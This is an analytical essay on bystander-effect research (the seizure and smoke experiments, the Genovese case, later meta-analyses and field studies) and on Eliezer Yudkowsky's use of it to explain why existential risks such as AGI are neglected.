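# Bystander apathy as an explanation for the neglect of existential risk

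## The bystander experiments and the two explanations given for them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some people who study such risks believe that the world neglects them, meaning that it spends less effort on them than their probability and stakes warrant, though this is open to dispute for any given risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, suggested in a 2008 book chapter that people may neglect threats to everyone for the same reason that witnesses in a group ignore smoke. He was drawing on the bystander effect, or bystander apathy, which is the finding in social psychology that a person is less likely to act in an emergency when others are present than when alone.

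The American social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané began this research in the 1960s, after newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing during the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. In one of their experiments, participants heard a stranger have a seizure. In another, they sat in a room that filled with smoke. Only the smoke participants could see one another, and the results also differ in whether the group as a whole did badly, though writers often cite the two experiments as instances of a single finding.

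### The seizure study

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, told students at New York University that they would discuss the problems of college life over an intercom, each in a separate room to avoid embarrassment. The experimenter, who would otherwise have been the obvious person in charge, promised not to listen. Each speaker's microphone would be live for about two minutes, with all the others off.

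Each trial had only one real participant, and all the other voices were recordings. The first was a young man who haltingly admitted that he was prone to seizures, particularly when studying hard. When he spoke again, he grew loud and incoherent, asked for help, choked and said he was going to die. The recording cut out 125 seconds after that turn began. To get help, the participant only had to walk into the corridor, where an assistant was sitting. The experimenters stopped the trial after six minutes.

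In the main comparison Darley and Latané varied one thing, the number of other people whom the participant believed to be listening.

| Witnesses, including the participant | Participants tested | Acted before the fit ended | Time to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Chance would rarely produce differences this large (p < .02), though the samples are small, and 31% is only four people out of 13. The percentages also exclude the people who left the room after the victim's voice cut out. By the end of the six minutes, all of the lone witnesses had reported the fit, compared with 62% of those who thought that four others were listening. More time would probably not have changed much, since nobody who stayed in the room for the first three minutes left after that.

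Darley and Latané proposed diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, meaning that each witness feels less obliged to act because others could act instead. A lone witness is the only person who can help and bears all the blame if no help comes, whereas five witnesses share both the duty and the potential blame. Darley and Latané added that a witness who cannot observe the others may assume that somebody has already gone for help. Unlike a weakened sense of duty, this assumption is a belief about the facts. It may well be correct, and a witness who holds it can do nothing with a clear conscience. The experiment does not separate the effect of this belief from the effects of shared duty and shared blame.

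The design rules out a rival explanation, that witnesses take their cue from the calm of the people around them, because the participants could not observe anyone else's reaction. Whatever held them back came from merely believing that others were there.

There is less evidence about what participants were thinking. Those in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but unaffected by them, which is hard to reconcile with the table unless people are poor judges of their own motives. When Darley and Latané gave 65 participants a checklist of thoughts they might have had, 26 ticked that they hadn't known exactly what was happening, 20 that it must be some sort of fake and 18 that they hadn't known what to do. No other thought got more than a few ticks.

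The people who failed to help do not seem to have been indifferent. Many of those who never left their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these people had never decided against helping and were still torn between the shame of doing nothing and the fear of making fools of themselves. Scores on scales of alienation, Machiavellianism and social responsibility did not predict who helped.

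One variation fits the theory poorly. If people leave responsibility to whoever is best able to help, a companion with medical training should make them slower to act. Five women heard the fit believing that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. All five reported it, and they were faster on average than women paired with an ordinary student. Darley and Latané replied that medical skill was irrelevant because anyone can walk down a corridor and find the experimenter. That is plausible, but five people are too few to settle the question.

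### The smoke study

In the second experiment, described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had students fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let white smoke in through a vent in the wall. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror as the smoke thickened.

Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) went out to report the smoke. Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three real participants, and someone reported it in only three of the groups (38%). Ten more students each shared the room with two confederates, who worked for the experimenters, posed as participants and had orders to ignore the smoke. One of the ten (10%) reported it. Yudkowsky's essay *Bystander Apathy*, on the site Read the Sequences, quotes these percentages from Latané and Darley's 1969 *American Scientist* article, "Bystander 'Apathy'". The quotation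 marks around "Apathy" fit their view that apathy was not the cause.

The students who stayed put said that they had not thought the smoke was from a fire, not that they had noticed a fire and left it to somebody else. Many had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and several for smog that the experimenters had added to imitate city life. Two suggested that it was a truth gas, meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

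These answers point to pluralistic ignorance, an idea the social psychologist Floyd Allport introduced about a century ago. The review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) defines it broadly, as when members of a group systematically misjudge what their peers think and feel. In an emergency, each witness hides concern, sees the others looking calm, and mistakenly infers that nothing is wrong.

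Smoke from a vent is ambiguous, so a person who notices it glances at the others to find out how worried to be. Nobody likes to look panicky over what may be nothing, so each person glances only briefly and stays composed. Each therefore sees two calm faces, takes them as evidence that the smoke is harmless, becomes a little less worried, and looks even calmer to the next person who glances over. As a result, three people who would each have acted if alone can all end up doing nothing.

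Katja Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes people who suspect danger but do not want to look frightened from people who see relaxed companions and fail to interpret the smoke as dangerous. She notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation. The talk of steam and smog in the interviews supports it if taken at face value. But a student who stayed in a smoky room for fear of looking silly has every reason to say afterwards, and perhaps to believe, that it never looked like a fire, so the interviews are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters in practice because better evidence of danger would help people who have misread the situation, whereas people who fear embarrassment need some assurance that others will not laugh at them.

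The smoke study does not isolate pluralistic ignorance quite as neatly as the seizure study isolates diffusion of responsibility. Diffusion of responsibility does fit the smoke study poorly. The participants were in the room themselves, so anyone who left the matter to others was risking their own safety and not only a stranger's. They could also see that no one had gone for help, so they could not assume that somebody already had. Still, any of the three could easily have reported the smoke for all of them, and nothing in the design prevented each from waiting for another to do it. It is safer to conclude that pluralistic ignorance added to any diffusion of responsibility in the smoke study.

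### Individual rates and group rates

The percentages in the seizure table are individual rates, the chance that a given witness acts, while the 38% from the smoke study is a group rate, the chance that at least one witness in the group acts. The group rate is the one that matters to a victim, because one phone call is usually enough.

If each of *n* witnesses acts with probability *p*, and their decisions are independent, then the chance that nobody acts is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The group rate is what remains:

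group rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the smoke study, a lone student acted 75% of the time. If three such students paid no attention to one another, all three would fail to act only about 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), so somebody should have reported the smoke in 98% of groups, but somebody did in only 38%. By the same formula, a group rate of 38% implies an individual rate of roughly 14%, not far from the 10% of students who reported the smoke while sitting with two actors. Real strangers, each privately unsure, seem to have held one another back about as much as actors instructed to do so.

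So the groups did worse than three independent people would have, and also worse than one person. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. If the true reporting rate were 98%, a result as low as three groups out of eight would almost never occur by chance. But if groups and lone students were equally likely to report the smoke, a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur about 9% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. With only eight groups, this is limited evidence that a group does worse than one person.

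In the seizure study, a lone witness acted 85% of the time. If five witnesses each act 31% of the time, all five will fail to act about 16% of the time, so at least one will act about 84% of the time. For two witnesses at 62% each, the figure is 86%. The larger number of witnesses almost exactly offsets the drop in each one's willingness to help, so on these figures the victim is no worse off with five witnesses than with one. This calculation assumes that witnesses act independently, which is fair here because the participants could not influence one another.

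Darley and Latané made this calculation themselves, and the result fits badly with the opening pages of their paper, where they describe responsibility as shared among onlookers and conclude, "As a result, no one helps." Their figures suggest that someone usually would help, but late. At 45 seconds into the fit, a lone witness had a roughly 50% chance of having gone for help, while the chance that anyone in the group of five had done so was nil. After the first minute, the chance that someone had gone for help was high in every condition. A minute's delay may matter a great deal to someone who is choking, but it is a different result from nobody helping.

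The 84% is also imprecise. A result of four people out of 13 is compatible with a true individual rate anywhere from about 13% to 58%, which would put the group rate for five witnesses between about 49% and 99%. The seizure study shows no collective failure, but it is too small to rule one out.

A larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. In 1981 Latané and Steve Nida reviewed more than 50 studies of helping, and Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reanalyzed their data. Where witnesses knew of one another but could not see or talk to one another, as in the seizure study, groups produced help 89% of the time and lone people 82%. Latané and Nida had put the second figure at 84% and found no significant difference; Stalder traced this to an averaging error, which Nida confirmed. Larger groups in these studies were also more likely to produce help, even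 though each member was less likely to give it. Because the groups were imaginary, like those in the seizure study, their rates were calculated with the formula above, not observed. However, Stalder found the same pattern in three later studies of requests for help sent by e-mail or over the internet, two of which used real groups.

The results for face-to-face groups are worse and less clear. In the studies that used real groups, lone people helped 61% of the time, pairs 51% and groups of three 49%. Groups did significantly worse than individuals in paired comparisons. Yet group size had almost no correlation with the chance of help, and weighting the results of all the studies by sample size erased the groups' disadvantage. The effect is usually milder than in the smoke study, where the rate fell from 75% to 38%.

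Latané and Nida reason that diffusion of responsibility is the only force inhibiting witnesses who cannot observe one another. Under those conditions, the victim tends to be slightly better off with a group than with a single witness. Stalder concludes that diffusion of responsibility alone may be too weak to outweigh the advantage of having more potential helpers, but cautions that the studies in which witnesses could see each other may differ in other ways from those in which they could not. If the inference holds, anyone explaining how a whole group can fail where one person would have acted has to rely mainly on what people infer from each other's expressions.

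## Yudkowsky's argument from bystanders to existential risk

Yudkowsky makes this argument in a few paragraphs near the end of *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He had a draft ready in August 2006, and the book came out in 2008. Most of the chapter is about mistakes individuals make when they estimate probabilities, such as overconfidence. He discusses bystander apathy last, to answer a question people sometimes ask him: if an existential risk is real, why aren't more people doing something about it?

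### The argument in the 2008 chapter

Suppose a woman reads that an engineered virus could end human life. She can't easily check this, because the evidence is technical and there is no earlier human extinction to compare. She therefore looks at how other people are reacting, much as the students in the smoky room looked at one another. Almost everyone is carrying on as usual, so she decides that the danger is probably exaggerated, or at least not urgent, and does the same.

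But most of those other people never checked either. They stayed calm because others seemed calm, and she is now one of the calm people whom the next reader will see. Inaction can sustain itself this way even if the virus is a real threat and nobody is selfish or stupid. Yudkowsky replies "you may have just answered your own question" to anyone who asks why others are not responding and waits for the answer before responding, since that person is doing what the others are doing.

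Yudkowsky presents watching others as only "one possible component" of the answer, and just before this he lists ten other reasons why people might neglect a real risk. They may be overconfident, or have no past extinction to remember. They may prefer charitable projects with better odds of success, whatever the stakes, or feel that they have done their share by giving to another cause. Films in which somebody always saves the world may colour their expectations. All ten could affect a person who did not know what anyone else was doing, so in principle they could explain the neglect without bystander apathy. Yudkowsky does not estimate how much each contributes. He had little to base an estimate on because, as he notes, there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk. He extends the findings from the smoky-room experiment to existential risk by analogy.

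He also overstates the experimental evidence when he writes that larger groups are less likely to act "not only individually, but also collectively". He cites both the smoke study and the seizure study, but only the smoke study supports the claim about collective action. In his summary, five bystanders helped the student with the seizure 31% of the time, but that is the rate for each individual. The rate for the group works out almost the same as for a lone witness. This correction doesn't undermine his argument, which depends on people misreading one another's calm, because only the participants in the smoke study could see one another. But it does mean that only one of the two experiments he cites supports the argument.

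### A cause of neglect and a reason to discount silence

The argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The causal claim is that people neglect existential risks partly because they watch one another. The evidential claim is that other people's inaction is only weak evidence of safety.

The evidential claim can hold even if the causal claim fails. If everyone ignored a risk because they had seen too many films, their inaction would be just as poor a guide to the danger. The causal claim also assumes that there is neglect to explain, which is not the case if the danger is imaginary and people are right to ignore it.

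Neither claim shows that any risk is real. A man who predicts that the world will end next week can also blame bystander apathy when nobody listens. The evidential claim removes one reason for dismissing his prediction, but he still has to support it.

A group's silence can be weak evidence of safety, as figures from the smoke study illustrate. Suppose something is drifting through a vent into each of 200 rooms. In 100 rooms it is smoke from a fire and in the other 100 it is harmless steam, so the chance of danger in any one room is 50% before anyone reacts. Each room holds three people who behave like the real groups, which reported the smoke 38% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody ever reports harmless steam. All 100 harmless rooms then stay silent, as do 62 of the dangerous ones. Of these 162 silent rooms, 62 are dangerous, or about 38%. (The match with the reporting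 rate is a coincidence.) The group's silence has lowered the chance of danger only from 50% to 38%.

If the three people in each room instead ignore one another, and each reports a real fire 75% of the time, all three will stay silent in fewer than two of the 100 dangerous rooms. Their silence lowers the chance of danger to about 1.5%. The same method gives figures for a student alone and for a student sitting with two confederates.

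| Who stays silent | Chance of silence if the danger is real | Chance of danger, given silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One student beside two passive confederates | 90% | 47% |
| Three students who can see one another | 62% | 38% |
| One student alone | 25% | 20% |
| Three students acting independently | 1.6% | 1.5% |

On these figures, silence from three people watching one another is weaker evidence of safety than silence from one person alone. It is weaker still without the simplifying assumption. If groups also report harmless steam 10% of the time, their silence lowers the chance of danger only to about 41%.

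A person's initial estimate of the danger also matters. Someone who initially puts the chance of danger at 1% should lower it to about 0.6% after seeing a group do nothing. Learning that the group's inaction is weak evidence gives that person a reason to stay close to 1%, but not to go above it.

Nobody knows how often societies respond to real threats of extinction, so the 38% should not be applied to such threats. It is still important to find out whether the calm people have looked at the evidence for themselves. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay *Bystander Apathy* objected that it is not biased to infer that smoke is harmless when other people are confident it is. The objection is fair when those people know something. If hundreds of astronomers have each worked out an asteroid's path and none of them is worried, their calm is excellent evidence, but the calm of a public that relies on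 them adds almost nothing to it.

After the bystander argument, Yudkowsky adds a section headed "A final caution", which also applies to his own argument. He writes that any true but uncomfortable idea will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error. He therefore argues that critics should look first for factual errors in a claim, and that if they find none, the claimant's psychology does not matter. The yearly probability of an asteroid strike, for example, can only be estimated from astronomy and the historical record, not by calling a novel about a strike naive or morbid. Earlier in the chapter he warns that people who learn about biases and then look for them only in their opponents become slower to change their own minds.

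By that standard, the bystander argument is a reasonable reply to someone whose only objection is that nobody else seems worried, but it doesn't answer a virologist who has given reasons why a particular virus could not spread.

### The 2009 posts

Yudkowsky's later writing explains bystander apathy less by responsibility and more by embarrassment. In his 2009 essay *Bystander Apathy*, he asks whether people in groups fail to act mainly because they expect to escape blame. He thinks this may contribute, but for two reasons he doubts that it is the whole cause. The smoke in the experiment could have harmed the participants themselves, so they had a selfish reason to report it even if no one would blame them. He also says that telling people about the bystander effect weakens it, although it makes them no more likely to be blamed.

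The point about smoke is sound, but it does not apply to the seizure study, where the danger was to somebody else and a witness who did nothing risked only guilt and blame.

He then considers an evolutionary explanation. Early humans lived in small bands of relatives, where whoever helped first would bear the burden while the others shared the genetic benefit of a saved relative. Natural selection might then have favoured waiting for someone else. Yudkowsky rejects this because once a whole group was failing to act, a gene for helping immediately ought to spread. He adds that people in the experiments didn't wait a long time before helping, but simply failed to help. That is true of the smoke study, but nearly the reverse is true of Darley and Latané's seizure study, where the main effect of a larger group was to delay help.

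Yudkowsky's preferred explanation is that people did not evolve to deal with emergencies among strangers. He adds that nervousness about acting in public may play a part, because being the first to move can look like a bid for status. He mentioned this nervousness only in passing in 2009, but eight years later he made a very similar idea central to his argument.

The next day, in *Collective Apathy and the Internet* (2009), Yudkowsky extended the idea to much larger groups. People online do not know how many others are present or who they are. They cannot exchange glances, and nobody will single them out for doing nothing. He suspected that these conditions make it harder for strangers to organize, and suggested that websites show the names and photographs of the first people to help a cause, so that later visitors would see others acting. He had charities and open-source software projects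 in mind. He offered no data, and commenters replied with examples of online strangers who had organized very well, including the Anonymous campaign against Scientology. The experiments do not clearly support him either, since Stalder's reanalysis suggests that when witnesses cannot see one another, a victim is about as likely to get help from a group as from a single person.

### The fire alarm

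Yudkowsky returned to the smoke study in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Some researchers thought work on making AGI safe could wait until it was closer. Yudkowsky replied that the signal they were waiting for would never come.

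Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gets people to leave by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Nobody then loses face by walking out. He thinks an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he cannot remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. Yet people who would sit still in a smoky room get up and leave when they hear an alarm. If they had hesitated over the smoke because they thought a fire was unlikely, they should hesitate even more over the alarm. He concludes that they stayed in the smoky room because they were worried about looking foolish.

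Yudkowsky's 2017 essay changes his 2008 argument. The 2008 chapter names both diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance, and its bystanders search one another's faces for information. The 2017 essay mentions only pluralistic ignorance, and its bystanders already half suspect a fire but are afraid to show it. Latané and Darley had instead favoured the explanation that their participants misread the smoke. Yudkowsky expects his readers to feel just as awkward however much evidence arrives, so he tells them to act despite the feeling.

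Habit is a simpler explanation than embarrassment for why people respond more readily to fire alarms than to smoke. Schools and employers drill people to leave a building when the bell rings, but nobody has had a similar drill for a little smoke. Habit could account for much of the difference even if embarrassment played no part.

He has different grounds for predicting that AI will have no alarm. He expects signs of progress, but he expects people to be able to dispute every one. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could conclude that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than they had thought. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not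 sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky says that such cases do not show AGI to be near, since people also said "fifty years" when fifty years was right. He selected these cases, and they have nothing to do with bystanders. The smoke study helps explain why people might need an alarm, but it is not evidence about whether AI will have one.

Pluralistic ignorance would require that the composure of AI experts hide private doubt, and Yudkowsky's main evidence that it does is an anecdote. At a conference, most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He took this to mean that the panel's earlier confidence had been for the benefit of the audience. But he may have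 asked a much harder question. A researcher can be confident that AGI is far off and still struggle to identify the least impressive task that AI will not be able to do in two years.

He also asks readers to suppose that they think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, but feel too uncertain to act on it. They then imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees on what people should do about it. If acting suddenly feels much easier, he argues, then their hesitation was never about the date. But besides reducing embarrassment, universal agreement would be evidence that the estimate was sound, and would make any plan that needs many participants more likely to work. Even someone with no fear of looking silly could therefore reasonably find it easier to act.

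An alarm could also remove people's embarrassment about believing in a danger without removing the diffusion of responsibility. The British Psychological Society describes an online experiment in which more than 2,000 people played market traders earning $1 a day. Sometimes the market manager needed one trader's help. Whoever helped lost half of that day's earnings, and if nobody did, every trader was fined $1. In one version, the traders learned that a loudspeaker had announced the need for help, which made it common knowledge. Nobody could then be embarrassed about believing that help was needed, but each trader would still be 50 cents better off if somebody else helped. A fire alarm works well partly because leaving a burning building benefits the person who leaves. Research on AI safety is closer to helping the manager, because one person does the work and everybody benefits.

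Yudkowsky still points to embarrassment. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), published by the news site Semafor just before his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out, quotes him as saying, "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist." An online supplement to the book, *Will there be warning shots?*, is more tentative than the 2017 essay about future alarms. It says that whether major events will raise more alarm about AI is not "an easy call", and that humanity is not prepared to take full advantage of such events if they happen. This is compatible with the earlier prediction, since an event can frighten many people and still leave them disagreeing about what it meant.

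## Whether bystanders in real emergencies fail to act

Yudkowsky's argument holds only if the presence of other people makes bystanders less likely to act in real emergencies, not just in a few experiments from the 1960s. The murder that prompted those experiments is poor evidence of this effect.

### The Genovese murder

Winston Moseley killed Kitty Genovese in Kew Gardens, Queens, early on 13 March 1964. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that 38 citizens had watched for more than half an hour while he attacked her three times, and that nobody called the police until she was dead. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) checked this account against the trial transcripts, other legal documents and the research of Joseph De May, a lawyer and local historian. It found no evidence that there were 38 eyewitnesses,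 that the witnesses watched the murder, or that they all did nothing.

Five residents of nearby flats testified at the trial. Three had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none reported seeing a stabbing. One had looked out, seen the two "standing close together, not fighting or anything", and gone back to bed. Another shouted at Moseley and frightened him off. Genovese then got to her feet and walked unsteadily round the corner, out of these witnesses' sight. Moseley attacked her again in a stairwell, where only one of the known witnesses could see them. She was still alive when the police arrived.

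Some of the neighbours may still have behaved badly. Charles Skoller, the assistant district attorney, said his office found only about half a dozen usable eyewitnesses, but he thought more than 38 people could have heard the screams. He also said the prosecution kept two witnesses off the stand because their "horrible conduct" might distract the jury. However, a former police officer who was 15 at the time swore that his father had called the police after the first attack. Manning and colleagues do not think anyone can establish who called from such recollections, many of them decades old.

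The experiments do not depend on the newspaper's account, because Darley and Latané counted what their own participants did. Manning and colleagues make the same point, and they describe the bystander effect as one of the most robust findings in social psychology. But the correction removes the best-known example of an entire group failing to help. All ten popular textbooks that Manning and colleagues examined told the story and said that nobody intervened or called the police while Genovese was alive. A student who reads about the experiments alongside that story could easily conclude that a crowd will do nothing, when the experiments mostly show that each person is less likely to act in a crowd than alone.

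### Danger and ambiguity

Most bystander experiments involve little danger to anyone, so they leave open whether people behave better when more is at stake. *The bystander phenomenon revisited* (Jarrett, 2005) describes an experiment by Peter Fischer and colleagues, which appeared in a journal the following year. Its 86 participants believed they were watching live video of strangers flirting in the next room. The first two couples met uneventfully. In the third clip, an actor grew aggressive towards a woman and eventually violent. Some participants saw a scrawny attacker and others a huge one. Half of the participants watched alone, and the other half sat with a confederate, who shrugged when the trouble started and said he or she didn't want to get involved.

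| Attacker | Went to help when alone | Went to help beside a passive companion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scrawny man | 50% | 6% |
| Huge man | 44% | 40% |

A passive companion cut the rate of helping to 6% when the attacker was scrawny but made hardly any difference when he was huge. However, if the four conditions were about equal in size, each had only 21 or 22 people. The 6% is then probably one participant, and the true drop in the second row could be 30 points rather than the four observed. The experiment is good evidence of a bystander effect at low danger and weaker evidence that high danger eliminates it.

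Five years later, a larger test, *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), combined 105 results from research between the 1960s and 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of other people reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. By a standard conversion, if 50% of lone witnesses would help, about 35% of accompanied witnesses would. If two accompanied witnesses decide independently, at least one will help 58% of the time, so the victim is more likely to get help than with a lone witness. This may not hold if the witnesses also influence each other.

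The effect varies a lot around this average. Fischer and colleagues found that it was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when an attacker was present, and when helping carried a physical risk. In some dangerous emergencies, the presence of others did not reduce helping at all. The effect was also weaker when the other bystanders were all men, when they were not strangers, and when they were real participants rather than passive confederates. This last result suggests that experiments with confederates exaggerate how much ordinary bystanders inhibit one another, although in the smoke study real groups did about as badly as students sitting with confederates.

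Fischer and colleagues explain the pattern by how quickly people recognize an emergency. A witness to obvious danger recognizes it at once, becomes more agitated, and is more likely to help. There is less to work out, so a companion's calm matters less. If this explanation is right, the bystander effect should be strongest when a threat is ambiguous, however serious it is. The smoke study fits this well. A fire can kill everyone in a building, but the students who stayed in the room said they hadn't thought there was a fire.

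The 2006 experiment fits this explanation less well. If clearer danger makes people more likely to help, lone participants should have helped more often against the huge man than against the scrawny one, but they did not. Perhaps fear of the huge man cancelled out the extra urgency. The companion's behaviour is also hard to explain this way, because saying that you don't want to get involved doesn't suggest that the woman is safe. Participants who stayed put beside the companion may have understood the danger but felt awkward about interfering when somebody else had just declined to.

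Fischer and colleagues offer a second reason why the bystander effect is weaker in some emergencies. Other bystanders can provide physical support, as when two people restrain an attacker whom one would be afraid to approach. This reason has nothing to do with ambiguity, and it would matter little in a danger that people cannot physically restrain.

### Street conflicts on camera

Experimenters cannot ethically stage serious violence in front of a crowd, so Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I Be Helped?*, used surveillance footage. They studied 219 clips of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. The conflicts ranged from animated disagreements to grave violence, with an average of about 16 bystanders per clip. Research assistants counted bystanders as intervening if they tried to calm the conflict (for instance by gesturing, standing between the two sides or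 pulling an aggressor away) or if they helped or consoled a victim.

At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the clips, and an average of nearly four did so per clip. Philpot and colleagues found no significant difference between the three countries, although people consider central Cape Town much less safe than the other two places.

Each extra bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.10 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.18). Odds are the chance that somebody intervenes divided by the chance that nobody does, so a 90.9% chance means odds of 10 to 1. Ten more bystanders would raise those odds to about 26 to 1, or a 96% chance. This is a correlation, and busy streets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Still, Stalder found that group size made almost no difference to the chance of help in experiments where witnesses could see one another, so this result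 is more favorable to crowds.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the statement in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter that larger groups are less likely to act collectively, at least in street conflicts. They do not refute the bystander effect, because Philpot and colleagues measured how often at least one person in a group intervened. Without lone witnesses for comparison, they could not tell whether each person was less willing to act in company. Their results are compatible with a strong individual effect. Nearly four interveners among 16 bystanders is about 23%. If each bystander would have intervened half the time when alone, being in a crowd cut that rate by more than half, yet victims got help in nine out of ten conflicts.

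Earlier researchers had reported much lower rates of intervention in real violence. One study of official case files found a rate of 10.8%, a later one found 73.8%, and observers in bars saw somebody try to calm things down in 26% to 40% of assaults. Philpot and colleagues think that files and observers miss a lot of what happens in a chaotic fight. Their definition of intervention was generous, since a single calming gesture counted, but the footage had no sound, so they could not count anyone who only shouted. They also checked whether consoling victims had inflated the total, and found only one clip in a sample of 85 in which consolation was the only intervention.

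How the clips were chosen matters more here, because camera operators recorded incidents they recognized as conflicts and would rarely have captured trouble that nobody could identify as trouble. Most of the clips therefore show the kind of emergency in which Fischer and colleagues expect the bystander effect to be weak. They provide good evidence about how bystanders respond to street fights, but very little about how they respond to ambiguous signs of danger, such as smoke from a vent.

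### Replication

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considered whether the smoke study might be wrong. He said that he had read a number of replications and variations and that "the effect size is blatant". He did not expect the finding to fail to replicate, as many well-known psychology results had in the replication crisis, when other researchers repeated the experiments and got different results. But he added that everything now needed a "maybe-not marker".

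Nobody appears to have published a direct, preregistered replication of the smoke study, meaning one that repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, with the sample size and analysis chosen in advance. *Bystander Effect*, a teaching chapter by Barleben and O'Mahony on the website of the open-science organization FORRT, calls the effect robust on the basis of meta-analyses and conceptual replications, which test the same idea by different methods. For example, it reports that people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of the 56 comparisons in Latané and Nida's 1981 review. With that much agreement, it would be surprising if the effect on individuals did not exist, though it may be smaller than the published average if journals were less likely to publish studies that found no effect.

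The conceptual replications provide mixed evidence. In one, Manchester United supporters came across a jogger who had fallen over, and they were more likely to help if he wore their team's shirt. The researchers varied the shirt, not the number of witnesses, so the study provides little evidence about the bystander effect. In another, women watched footage of a man attacking a woman. They said the presence of other women would make them more likely to intervene, but the presence of men would make them less likely to.

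Grace links to a filmed rerun of part of the smoke study, in which a fire alarm rings as well. A person alone jumps up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stay in their seats. The film is vivid, but its makers could choose which participants to show.

"Blatant" fairly describes one of the two main comparisons in the smoke study. Lone students reported the smoke 75% of the time, while students beside two passive actors reported it 10% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 700 tries, and the gap is roughly five times the average effect in the 2011 meta-analysis. But the comparison included 34 students in total, so the gap would probably be smaller in a bigger study. The evidence is much weaker for the comparison with groups of real participants, on which Yudkowsky's claim of collective failure depends.

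### A model of embarrassment

A recent mathematical model supports his emphasis on embarrassment, though it adds little new data. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) describes a bus passenger deciding whether to offer a seat to someone who may be pregnant. The passenger will feel proud if the offer is well received and embarrassed if anybody disapproves. The model assigns staying seated a value of zero.

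Suppose that *n* people are in a position to disapprove, and the passenger thinks that each will do so with probability *r*. The chance *s* that at least one disapproves is

*s* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If embarrassment is *x* times as painful as pride is pleasant, the passenger should make the offer only when

(1 − *s*) − *s**x* > 0

With *r* at 12% and *x* at 2, the results are as follows.

| People who might disapprove | Chance that at least one does | Value of acting |
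| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 40% | −0.20 |

The passenger will make the offer in front of three people but not four, even without leaving the matter to anyone else or misreading anyone's face. In a real population, some people dread embarrassment more than others, so the share who act declines gradually as the crowd grows. Ng and Clifton also built a version in which people learn from experience. The effect gets worse in that version, because people who see someone else meet with disapproval become more cautious.

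In this model, each person's willingness to act can fall so quickly that the chance of anybody acting falls too. A whole group could therefore fail to act because its members fear being watched, without the mutual misreading that Latané and Darley favoured as an explanation. Stalder's reanalysis suggests that groups do worse when their members can see one another, but this fits both explanations, because people who can see one another can misread each other and also feel embarrassed in front of each other.

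Ng and Clifton compiled a database of 42 studies to compare with the model. Most of the studies tested only two or three group sizes, so they did not try to fit the model to them. Instead, they drew plausible curves beside data on restaurant tips, charity donations and e-mail requests, and the curves matched the e-mail data poorly. They concede that simple diffusion of responsibility would explain many of the results equally well. Their best argument against diffusion as a complete explanation is that the presence of other people also affects whether someone takes a free coupon, when nobody needs help and so there is no responsibility to share.

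They limit the model to ambiguous situations without physical danger. In their database, a bystander effect seems to appear in the studies of smoke, dropped objects, money and online requests, but not clearly in those of injuries, medical emergencies and crimes. This agrees with Fischer and colleagues, but the support is weaker than it looks because some of the studies report the chance that anybody intervened, which can stay the same even as each individual becomes less likely to help.

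### Whether learning about the effect weakens it

If people hold back because they misread one another or fear embarrassment, explaining the bystander effect to them might be enough to change their behaviour. In his 2009 essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky calls the effect one of the main cases he can recall in which telling people about a bias seems to reduce it strongly, though he cites no study. He suggests this is because the remedy is obvious and hard to overdo.

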